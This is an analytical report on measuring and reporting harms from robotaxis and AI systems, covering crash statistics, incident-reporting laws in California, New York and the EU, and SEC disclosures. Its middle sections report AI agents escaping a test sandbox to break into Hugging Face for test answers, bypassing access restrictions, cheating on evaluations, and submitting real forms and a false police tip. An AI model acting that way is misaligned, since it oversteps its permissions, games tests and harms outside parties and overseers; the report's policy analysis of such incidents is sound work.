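Robotaxis drive empty part of the time, with nobody inside to injure. Cathy Chase, head of the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, argued in a letter quoted by The Verge Today that this lowers the injury rate "by default". Waymo concedes that this accounts for some of the benefit, but replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with an airbag deployment are also down by 82%. I find the figures for pedestrians and cyclists even more persuasive, because an empty car can injure them as easily as a full one.

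Empty miles matter to passengers. If 40% of the miles were empty (a number chosen only for illustration), Waymo's rate would be 1.1 injury crashes per million miles with a passenger on board, instead of 0.67 per million miles overall. Crashes per mile is a good measure of the danger to people on the street, but someone deciding how to get home would want the risk per trip.

ArenaEV's *Autonomous EVs outperform human drivers according to Waymo safety data* objects that the average human driver's car may be old and lack modern safety technology. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, carried out with the reinsurer Swiss Re. Bodily injury claims were 92% lower than for human drivers overall and 90% lower than for drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021, so the car's age seems to explain little of the gap. No similar comparison removes drunk or distracted drivers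 from the benchmark, because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

Waymo also has an interest in the result. It argues that its method has passed peer review and that outsiders can download the data and match each crash to a federal report. This makes it hard to hide a serious crash. The mileage is harder to check because NHTSA doesn't collect it, though California's regulators collect some. ArenaEV reports that Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan thinks Waymo has driven far enough for accurate comparisons, and that similar results in different cities strengthen the conclusions.

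A lower crash rate per mile reduces the number of injuries only if robotaxis replace human driving. Somebody who takes a Waymo instead of the bus adds a car to the road. Waymo says that its service would have to increase total driving by more than 80% to cause a net rise in crashes, but this doesn't follow from its own rates. Crashes would rise from the first mile if all of Waymo's driving were added to existing traffic. If Waymo replaced human driving, its cars could cover about 5.6 miles for each human mile they replaced before injury crashes increased. Crash reports don't record how passengers would otherwise have travelled, so they can't show whether robotaxis reduce the number of injuries.

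### Too few miles to judge deaths

Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to compare deaths with a human benchmark. If human drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a round number near the national average, they would have about 2.7 over 271.3 million miles. An equally dangerous fleet would have a 7% chance of driving that far without a fatal crash, so even a perfect record would be weak evidence that the fleet was safer than human drivers. One extra fatal crash could also make the fleet look much worse than it is.

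Combining serious injuries with deaths gives more crashes to analyze, but still few. The 95% reduction is based on about three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Allowing for chance, the true reduction is probably between 85% and 99%. Waymo takes the severity of these injuries from police reports and marks it as unknown if it can't get a report by the time of publication. If two of these unknown cases turned out to be serious, the reduction would fall from 95% to 91%.

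Waymo also cites a study of deaths in which it reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in a simulator and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This suggests Waymo's cars would prevent many deaths caused by speeding or drunk driving, but a simulation of human crashes can't include new kinds of crash that only a robotaxi would cause. Quartz (2026) reports a related concern among analysts, that the data come only from urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

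### Tesla's figures

Up to 2025, Tesla's *Vehicle Safety Report* mainly covered cars with a human at the wheel. It counted crashes in which an airbag or similar restraint deployed and the Autopilot driver-assistance system had been on at some point in the five seconds before impact. Tesla divided these by the miles driven with Autopilot on and compared the result with a national average for all cars.

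That comparison is much weaker than Waymo's. Drivers tend to use Autopilot on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile, and Teslas are newer than the average American car. A low crash rate would also reflect the human driver, who is supposed to step in when the system makes a mistake. The airbag threshold is a particular problem for non-users, because a car can kill a pedestrian without setting off an airbag. NHTSA's order avoids this gap by requiring a report whenever a vehicle in the crash strikes a pedestrian or cyclist. This requirement also covers driver assistance.

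Tesla began a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in each car who could intervene. The order treats such cars as automated with or without a safety operator, so their crashes are subject to the same rules as Waymo's. A company can ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was operating within the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of what happened. In 2025 Tesla withheld the written accounts of its robotaxi crashes, while Waymo's were public. Readers could see, for example, that a Tesla had hit a cyclist, but not how the crash happened.

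### Losses outside the crash data

In July 2026, the US Department of Transportation told developers to stop driverless cars from getting in the way of police, fire engines and ambulances. Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* quotes the department as saying that a vehicle that can't deal safely with emergency crews is "a danger to the general public". A robotaxi that blocks an ambulance without touching anything has not crashed, and the order doesn't require a report. A patient who reaches hospital late as a result is an indirect victim, and no crash rate includes them. Emergency services could measure this harm by logging each delay and dividing the total by the number of calls they answer.

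The statistics also omit near misses, including some that hurt people. NHTSA's order defines a crash as a physical impact with another road user or with property. If a pedestrian breaks a wrist jumping out of a robotaxi's way but is not hit, the injury would probably go unreported. NHTSA refused to require reports of near misses because they would create extra work for companies. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the government is also developing rules for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road, but such rules would not by themselves produce a count of near misses.

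Waymo's crash rate omits some crashes that its federal reports include: those its car contributed to without contact, and those in which its car was parked in a proper space. Police records would not list a human driver's car in either case, so the omissions keep the comparison with human drivers fair. But the crash in the earlier example, in which another car hit a cyclist after a robotaxi braked, would be in NHTSA's file and not in Waymo's rate.

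These statistics largely leave out animals. The order's definition of a crash doesn't mention them, and a "vulnerable road user" has to be a person. A collision with a dog might qualify as a crash because it damaged the owner's property or dented the car, but the dog's injury does not itself trigger a report. A stray has no owner to complain. Waymo's injury rates also cover only people.

The order also applies only in the United States. Waymo plans to operate in London, Munich and Singapore, and NHTSA's data will not include pedestrians injured by Waymo's cars there, though local authorities may keep their own data. Waymo's published comparison with human drivers covers only five US metropolitan areas. It leaves out Houston and Dallas, where anyone has been able to hail a Waymo car since August 2026, because Waymo adds a city only once it has driven enough miles there. Waymo still reports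 crashes in both cities to NHTSA.

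## The Hugging Face break-in and what the law requires to be reported

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company, Hugging Face. California officials concluded that state law did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. Companies that build the most capable AI models have a much narrower duty to report incidents than robotaxi operators in the United States, which have five days to tell the government when one of their vehicles hits a cyclist.

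According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI was testing how good its AI agents were at hacking. An agent is a model that works through a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser. For the test, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop the agents from hacking. It kept them in a "sandbox", a closed environment that was supposed to have no route to the open internet. The agents found a way out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a public platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. Nobody had told them to leave the sandbox or attack a real company.

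Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. The first public report therefore came from the victim, a technology company able to spot an intruder.

The size of the episode depends on whether one counts incidents, companies, agents or actions, and none of these counts measures what the victims lost. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 automated actions. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found a message board where they could communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. CTech reports that, according to OpenAI, the incident also compromised four accounts at four other companies.

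### Critical safety incidents in California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its text, as archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to developers of "frontier" models, which are general-purpose models whose training takes more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report any "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event qualify:

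- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and death or bodily injury results.
- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not apply in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

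A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that the model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

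The threshold of 50 applies to a single incident, so 60 separate incidents with one death each would not meet it, even if the same model contributed to all of them. According to a California State Assembly committee summary, an earlier draft set the threshold at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion, so the enacted version is broader in this respect.

Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents through a confidential portal linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The office must review developers' reports but doesn't have to review the public's. All developers' reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. From 2027, the office must give the legislature and governor a yearly summary of anonymised, aggregated information.

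New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) note that the Act and a new Illinois law define a critical safety incident exactly as California does. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives New York's reporting deadline as 72 hours. Mengesha and colleagues point out that neither New York nor California requires public disclosure.

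### Serious incidents in the EU

The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold. Article 3(49) defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

- a death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights;
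- serious harm to property or the environment.

One death is enough to require a report, and there is no minimum financial loss. The word "indirectly" means the law also covers harm that happens through another person's decision. The European Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 gives the example of software that misreads a medical scan and leads a doctor to a wrong diagnosis.

Who has to report an incident depends on the type of AI. Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a public benefit. The system's provider must notify the authority of the member state where the incident occurred. The deadline is 15 days in most cases, 10 days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. If a death occurs outside the EU, there is no such authority to notify.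 The Act also excludes systems used only for military purposes.

In 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems. They will apply to uses such as hiring and benefits from December 2027, and to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2028. The Article 73 duty covers only high-risk systems, so it will have little practical effect before those dates.

Under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, providers of the largest general-purpose models, classed as having "systemic risk", have had to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay" since August 2025. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines of two days for disruption to critical infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths and 15 for other serious harm.

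| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU, high-risk systems | EU, largest general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest threshold for harm | One injury after loss of control or theft of weights; otherwise over 50 people or $1 billion | Same as California | One death or case of serious harm | One death or case of serious harm |
| Who must report | Frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Mainly providers | Providers |
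| To whom | State emergency office | State office | National authority | EU AI Office |
| What the public sees | Anonymised yearly summary | No disclosure required | No disclosure required | No disclosure required |
| Harm abroad | No limit by place | No limit in the definition | Only harm in the EU | No limit in Article 55 |
| Indirect harm | If the model materially contributes | Same as California | Yes | Yes |

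The American definitions cover harm to foreigners more fully than most counts in this field, because 51 deaths in Lagos would qualify as readily as 51 in Los Angeles. California's definition of property also includes intangible property, so a foreign company's lost data could count towards the $1 billion. Very few events would be large enough to qualify, however.

### A break-in, a suicide and a refused benefit

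The break-in killed and injured nobody and cost far less than $1 billion, which leaves only California's fourth category, deception. Arnold and Llerena think that the agents arguably deceived OpenAI by trying to pass its test with stolen answers, but that "deception" is hard to define for software that may simply have used every available means. They think the hardest thing to show is that the attack demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the emergency office, told a hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold".

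The law's exclusion for evaluations covers only deception in a test designed to provoke that deception. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking inside a sandbox, so the exclusion probably doesn't apply, although KQED describes the law as expressly excluding this kind of evaluation. The break-in fell outside the law because of the law's other conditions.

OpenAI notified EU authorities, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, but the notification alone doesn't prove that the company had to send one. The code's five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches fits the case best. Reporting is also separate from liability. The *Los Angeles Times* reported in November that California had sued OpenAI over the attack, alleging that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable.

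A user's suicide is a much greater loss, but California probably wouldn't require a report of that either. One death is far below 51, and the categories that accept a single death require theft of the weights or loss of control. SB 53 doesn't define loss of control, but a chatbot that replies badly to a person in crisis is still a product its developer is managing. In the EU, one death meets the threshold if the model directly or indirectly led to it. However, the provider is the first to judge whether it did, and may have only one side of a long conversation to go on. The parents' bereavement would not count separately under either law.

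Suppose a public agency's software wrongly refuses a disabled woman her housing benefit. The software is probably much smaller than a frontier model, in which case SB 53 wouldn't apply even if she died as a result. The EU treats software that decides eligibility for essential benefits as high-risk, so from December 2027 the refusal could be reportable if it breached her fundamental rights. Discrimination against disabled claimants would be a strong case, but an arithmetical mistake might not count. She can complain to the authority herself, but she would have to know or suspect that software was behind the refusal. The same problem of attribution keeps cases out of the news archives.

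### Dozens of incidents or tens of thousands

Few incidents with AI agents had been publicly documented before the break-in. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by METR, a research group that tests AI models, lists 24 from public sources, of which 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post. METR also judged more than 100 solutions in its own tests to be cheating, but listed only those it found most interesting.

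In September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an article for the news site Axios, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. METR counted cases that somebody had described in detail, while the Axios figure covers any step that an outside evaluator would consider problematic, so the gap between the two numbers does not mean that agents had become a thousand times worse in a few months. The Axios figure includes both tests and real use, and both successful and failed attempts to bypass safeguards. In some of the tests, the companies were trying to provoke misbehaviour. Most of the incidents had caused no known harm in the real world.

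The companies were also searching harder for incidents. CTech reports that OpenAI and outside experts were going back through old logs to reconstruct what had happened. Incidents from early in the year could therefore be counted in September, much as news archives add reports of old harms years later.

Mills's sources said the companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. If 5% of 400,000 runs had problems (both numbers are only illustrative), there would be 20,000 incidents, but there might be no victims outside the company.

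Incident counts also depend heavily on how severe an event must be to be included. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests that might have involved internet access and found three cases of unauthorised access to real systems, or one in 47,000, SecurityWeek reports. It later found a fourth in a batch that the first search had missed. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 model tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs in a test where the task was impossible without escaping. At that rate, 141,000 runs would produce about 2,100 attempts. The two figures are compatible because the first counts real intrusions and the second counts attempts under pressure.

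A British case shows the same effect in a single episode. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested agents running on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs (about 8%), according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*. The AI Incident Database recorded all of this as one incident, so the count is one, 10 or 19, depending on whether it covers incidents, affected runs or actions.

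For people outside the companies, counting those affected would be more useful. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents made close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high-school teacher. They also requested one page on a Vanderbilt University site tens of thousands of times, exposing a user's access key in a public log. Vanderbilt's case would be about a thousand times bigger than the teacher's if we counted actions, although each involved one website. Mills reports that OpenAI agents also leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users, though that number doesn't measure how many people lost their privacy.

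### Anthropic's October disclosure

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which described four kinds of misbehaviour by its Claude models. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a web tool. Anthropic said the cases found so far had "minimal real-world impact" and that it had notified each government agency involved. It did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

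Some details became public anyway. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form and used it to submit 20 incomplete visa applications over several months. The State Department processed none of them.

Another model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) dates the tip to 18 July and reports that Anthropic had asked the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. The police replied that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families". A false tip can waste detectives' time or raise the hopes of a family that has no connection with the software. "Minimal" may still be a fair description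 of the total impact, but the company that ran the test is poorly placed to make that judgment on behalf of the police or the family.

Hoefer writes that Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October. A legal deadline would not have prevented most of that delay, because California's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident. A company that takes two months to notice an incident can still report it on time.

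### Near misses, victims' reports and outside investigators

Several researchers have proposed wider reporting rules. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts near misses as incidents, meaning events that could have caused harm but did not. GovAI wants mandatory reporting to cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. GovAI's proposal would have covered the Hugging Face break-in and probably the visa applications. Including near misses would also make reporting depend less on luck, since behaviour that harms nobody in one case can harm a hospital in another.

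The US government has moved in this direction with voluntary guidance, which three federal agencies published in October 2026 for companies that train and test advanced agents. As Hoefer explains, the guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls. An incident counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the company, and the guidance defines near misses separately. Because the definition depends on what the agent did, it would cover the break-in but not a suicide after a conversation in which the chatbot broke no controls.

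Reports from victims could fill some of that gap. Wei and Heim cite an emergency-room study in which healthcare workers supplied most reports of new incidents, but patients and their families identified some too. They also cite an estimate that American aviation's reporting systems capture 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most of those reports came through one system, but at least ten others contributed. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Lee Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposed a similar mixture for AI, with mandatory reports from companies, voluntary reports and reports from the public.

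California's portal accepts reports from the public, but only of critical safety incidents, so letting more people report would achieve little unless that definition also changes. Victims also need to know what happened to them. Hugging Face could see that somebody had broken in, but not that the intruders were OpenAI's agents. GovAI calls for more reliable ways to trace an agent to its operator, which would help victims, perhaps most of all those without a security department, like the chemistry teacher.

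In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) object to using training compute as the criterion because an agent built on a small model can do a lot of damage if it has enough autonomy and the right tools. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm, a program that spreads itself between devices. The developer of a model that anyone can download may never hear about what goes wrong, so Matias and Zhang want reports from every company in the chain between developer and user. They would judge risk by an agent's autonomy, its tools and where it operates.

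The quality of a report also depends on the investigation behind it. OpenAI let the research groups METR and Redwood Research examine the break-in. Mission Local reports that they could cover only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards and response had worked. GovAI proposes requiring independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, and specifying what data companies must keep. Lee Dixon and Frase proposed a permanent investigation agency, like those that study transport accidents.

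### The case for narrow thresholds

The emergency office defended SB 53 to Mission Local by saying that the law was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is reasonable, since the office has many other emergencies to handle and serious incidents would be hard to find if companies had to report each of the tens of thousands that Axios described. The law's preamble also says that it aims to avoid burdening smaller companies.

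According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the bill's supporters also narrowed it to address opposition. They dropped independent audits and raised the revenue at which a developer counts as "large" from $100 million to $500 million. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stronger predecessor, SB 1047, in 2024. Its sponsor, Scott Wiener, believes SB 1047 would have covered the break-in if it had become law.

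The most serious objection is that companies have a reason not to be candid, because a report of what failed and what the engineers knew could help a plaintiff or prosecutor. Wei and Heim argue that a system for learning from failures and a system for punishing them usually need opposite designs, because fear of fines discourages people from reporting. A company that must report everything it finds also has a reason to look less carefully. GovAI suggests trying legal protection for companies that report early and candidly.

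These arguments are better reasons for keeping reports of minor events short and protected than for leaving those events out. Arnold and Llerena would reserve urgent deadlines for severe incidents and let companies report the rest periodically, with some of the information anonymised and combined. The road-safety regulator similarly has operators report less serious robotaxi crashes monthly. Its files can be public because the crashes happened on public roads, but a report on an AI agent may describe a weakness that others could exploit.

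OpenAI now wants California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI proposes that the law cover conduct that could get past an outside party's security and compromise that party's confidential information. This definition would cover the Hugging Face break-in, and the word "could" suggests that it would also cover some near misses. It would probably still exclude the false homicide tip, the suicide and the refused benefit, because no AI system broke through anyone's security in those cases.

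## AI risks disclosed to investors

Developers' incident reports go to officials in California, New York and the EU, and the public sees little of them. But companies that sell shares to the public in the United States must describe their main risks in public filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A company can be held liable if its filings mislead investors.

A fact belongs in a filing if it is material. Under a Supreme Court definition from 1976, that means a reasonable investor would probably think it important. Suppose a company's delivery robot breaks a pedestrian's leg. The injury is material if it might lead to a lawsuit, a recall or a loss of customers large enough to interest an investor. The pedestrian's own loss doesn't count, because only the investor has what cost-benefit analysis calls standing.

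Under "double materiality", companies also disclose serious effects on other people, even if those effects never cost the company anything. The EU's sustainability reporting rules take this approach. Defenders of the investor-only test reply that harm to others eventually costs the company money through fines, lawsuits or lost revenue, so the two approaches should lead to much the same disclosures.

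*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) found that the share of companies mentioning AI in their annual reports to the SEC rose from 13% in 2020 to 51% in 2024. According to the National Law Review, the AI risk that S&P 500 companies cite most often is damage to their own reputation, which 38% of them mention.

### Matching incidents with filings

Allmendinger and colleagues tested whether companies warn investors about the harm AI does to other people. They compared 9,001 incidents from the news-based archives with 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had developed or used the systems involved. They sorted the incidents and the AI risks in the filings into the same 24 types, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and false information. A company got credit for warning of the right type of risk, since nobody could expect it to predict a particular event.

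The researchers checked whether a company had disclosed the type of risk before the harm began, and whether it did so in its next annual or quarterly filing or reported the incident itself. Only 1,901 incidents involved a company with filings both before and after. Each had one of four outcomes:

| Outcome | Disclosed before | Disclosed after | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | Yes | Yes | 845 | 44.5% |
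| Eventually disclosed | No | Yes | 99 | 5.2% |
| Dropped | Yes | No | 7 | 0.4% |
| Missed | No | No | 950 | 50.0% |

In one of two November 2024 incidents involving Alphabet, Google's parent company, a graduate student asked the Gemini chatbot about the problems of ageing adults and received a message telling him to die. Alphabet's latest annual report at the time had warned that its AI work "may give rise to risks related to harmful content", which covers the incident. The next report repeated the warning and added publicity rights to the list of risks, but that passage did not mention the student.

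In the other incident, independent Turkish news sites lost search traffic. Alphabet disclosed no matching type of risk before or afterwards, so the incident is missed.

### Which harms are missing

Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, which include malfunctions, false output and attacks on the AI itself. They disclosed it for somewhat under half of discrimination and privacy incidents, and for four of the 169 incidents (2%) involving what the study calls social system harms. These harms include disinformation, mass surveillance, damage to the public's sources of information and the concentration of power.

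The gap also appears within individual companies. Alphabet had disclosed the relevant risk beforehand for 66% of its system failures but for none of its social system harms. At Microsoft, the figures were 60% and zero.

Some filings do mention harm to people outside the company. Tesla had disclosed the relevant risk before 93% of its incidents, including one in which a car on Autopilot hit five police officers. Its annual report had said that its vehicles had been, and would be, in accidents "resulting in death or personal injury". Across the whole sample, companies disclosed the type of risk involved in 951 incidents, either before or after the incident. For 525 of these, at least one relevant passage mentioned harm to someone other than the company, while for another 365 the passages mentioned harm only to the company.

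Amazon had warned investors of the relevant risk in just 8 of 150 incidents. In December 2018, one of its warehouse robots in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent, which put 24 workers in hospital. Amazon mentioned no AI harm in its annual reports before or after the accident. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that investors judge an incident against the whole company, so it may not be material at a company of Amazon's size. The same injuries could be material at a small robotics firm, even though the harm to the workers would be the same.

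Companies missed 68% of incidents in 2022 but only 26% in the first half of 2026. The drop is probably due more to longer lists of risks than to companies learning from harm. Many companies added AI risks at about the same time, after the release of ChatGPT. Companies began to disclose a type of risk on 972 occasions, and only 6% of these came within a year after an incident of that type at the same company. The share of social system harms that companies missed barely fell, from 99% before 2024 to 96% since.

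### Checks on the coding

Two of Anthropic's Claude models did most of the classification, following written definitions and supplying a quotation for every label. The researchers compared the main model's labels with a person's on 100 incidents and 100 passages. Cohen's kappa was 0.92 for incidents and 0.89 for passages, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The second model mostly agreed with the main one, but that is weaker evidence because two models from the same developer may make the same mistakes.

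Even correct labels can make companies' disclosures look better than they are. In 89 of a sample of 94 covered incidents, the main model found a passage describing the harm that had occurred. In 43 of these, the passage was only a general statement, such as Microsoft's "AI algorithms may be flawed". The researchers found that half of the incidents were disclosed, but they treat that share as an upper bound because of such general statements.

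The contrast between 67% and 2% depends partly on sorting incidents into 24 types. With seven broader groups, companies disclosed 42% of social system harms in advance instead of 2%, while the figure for system failures stayed at 67%. But under the broader groups, a company that warns of wrong answers from a chatbot gets credit for disclosing damage to the public's sources of information, so the narrower types seem fairer. Chance doesn't explain the gap. When the researchers shuffled the types among each company's incidents in the same year, 29% of social system harms appeared to have been disclosed in advance, compared with 1% in the actual data.

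The study's largest limitation is that it leaves out private companies. Of the 9,001 incidents, 6,771 involved no company that files with the SEC. The missing companies include X, TikTok, Anthropic and OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet. The study therefore reveals little about deaths connected with ChatGPT or the sexual images made with Grok. Deliberate misuse and malicious actors account for 43% of all incidents but only 8% of those matched to filings, largely because the culprits are often unnamed.

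An undisclosed incident also doesn't show that a company broke the law, since the harm may not have been material. The researchers could see what companies disclosed but not what the incidents cost them, so they couldn't tell whether an undisclosed incident cost the company nothing or the company failed to disclose the cost.

### Incidents that companies name

It is much easier for companies to warn of a type of risk than to admit that something happened. In Allmendinger and colleagues' data, companies reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%, themselves. In April 2026, for example, hackers tricked Meta's AI support assistant into giving them control of other people's Instagram accounts. Meta had previously warned investors that its AI work "may introduce" vulnerabilities, and its next quarterly filing said, in effect, that the work had done so. The revised passage did not mention the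 stolen accounts.

Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, found a similar rate with a different method. They matched 307 incidents from the AI Incident Database to 21 listed companies and searched each company's filings from the 12 months after the incident. Companies identified four of the incidents (1.3%). For another three, companies disclosed a related lawsuit or investigation, though a second coder classified all three differently. For 278 incidents the researchers found only general language about the same kind of technology or harm, and for 22 they found nothing relevant. They also read all the filings in full for 40 of these 300 incidents and found no disclosure that their search had missed.

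The two studies show how much the inclusion rule matters. Their samples differ, so the figures in this table are only roughly comparable.

| What counts as disclosure | Share of incidents | Study |
|---|---|---|
| At least the same kind of technology or the same kind of harm | 93% | Chincholikar and Chawla |
| The same one of 24 types of risk, or the incident itself | 50% | Allmendinger and colleagues |
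| At least the same kind of technology and of harm, or a legal consequence | 30% | Chincholikar and Chawla |
| The incident itself | 1.3–1.7% | Both |

A company could cite the top row to argue that investors already hear about nearly everything, and a campaigner could cite the bottom row to argue that they hear almost nothing.

Most of the seven cases that Chincholikar and Chawla counted as substantive involved large costs or legal trouble. Zillow reported about $304 million in charges for closing a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes. General Motors reported a $478 million adjustment for restructuring Cruise, its robotaxi company. Both sums cover only the companies' own losses. None of the 70 incidents of misinformation or harmful content led to a substantive disclosure. Companies disclosed severe harms slightly more often than mild ones (2 of 42 compared with 4 of 215),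 but with so few cases the difference could easily be due to chance.

### The case for narrow disclosure

Paul Atkins, who chairs the SEC, defended the investor-only test in a July 2026 speech, *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Disclosure Reform and Shareholder Proposal Policy*. He argued that the common interest of reasonable investors is financial returns, and that double materiality has no basis in the Supreme Court's decisions. Long filings cost companies money and take up managers' time, and he thinks they can obscure important information. He quoted Justice Thurgood Marshall's warning about burying shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information".

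Atkins also complained that companies include some disclosures simply because a competitor has. The AI filings partly support this, since many companies adopted similar warnings at once, regardless of what had happened at their own firms. Adding a general sentence about harm to society to every annual report would raise the share of incidents covered but tell readers little.

Most American proposals for more disclosure would keep the financial test. In December 2025 an SEC advisory committee recommended that companies define AI, explain how their boards oversee it and report on material uses. Bloomberg Government's *SEC Chairman Atkins Spurns AI Reporting Push for Companies* (2025) reports that Atkins rebuffed the idea, saying that existing rules already require companies to disclose whatever is material. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) propose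 that companies report material AI incidents promptly, as they must for material cyberattacks. Their examples include service outages and errors that force a company to compensate many customers. This proposal would probably still leave out the Turkish news sites. Strauss and colleagues would also reverse changes made in 2012 that let large private firms avoid public reporting, which could require some of the AI developers now missing to report.

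The best reply to Atkins is that specific disclosures can prevent injuries. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a study of American mines, where injuries fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. Readers can't use a sentence about flawed algorithms to compare companies the way they can use safety records to compare mines.

Shareholders can also ask a company about harm to outsiders by submitting a proposal for its annual meeting. In September 2026 the SEC proposed to drop the federal rule that requires companies to publish such proposals, according to the Pulitzer Center's *U.S. Regulator Proposes Another Blow to Corporate Transparency*. No state requires companies to publish them. Atkins says that annual meetings are the wrong place for social debates with little bearing on returns.

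### Would fines and lawsuits bring outsiders in?

If disclosures to investors count only costs to the company, governments could make companies pay more for harm to outsiders, an approach Allmendinger and colleagues favour. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for prohibited uses of AI. For a hypothetical company with $400 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be $28 billion, large enough to matter to investors.

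The pattern of disclosure gives this idea some support. Companies disclose the risks of discrimination and privacy breaches, over which victims can often complain or sue, far more often than harms spread across society. Fraud fits as well. Companies missed 42% of incidents of fraud and manipulation, many of which involved scammers using a platform's tools or advertisements. American law largely protects platforms from liability for what others post, so platforms seldom bear the victims' losses. These are associations, and neither study shows that legal costs caused a company to disclose anything.

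Legal pressure may also lead companies to disclose a lawsuit but not the harm to the people behind it. After an EU fine over personalised advertising, Meta revised its next annual report but added nothing about that type of risk. Four of the seven dropped incidents followed settled lawsuits. Meta had disclosed AI-related privacy harm in a passage about litigation, some of it over face recognition. Meta left the passage out of its February 2022 annual report, although campaigners had reported three months earlier that its advertising systems were still collecting data on users under 18.

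Even a large payment can be small relative to the size of the company that makes it. Meta's face-recognition settlement in Illinois cost $650 million, which would be 0.16% of a year's turnover for a company that takes in $400 billion annually. A fine also depends on what a regulator can prove and what the law allows, so its size would be a poor estimate of the victims' losses.

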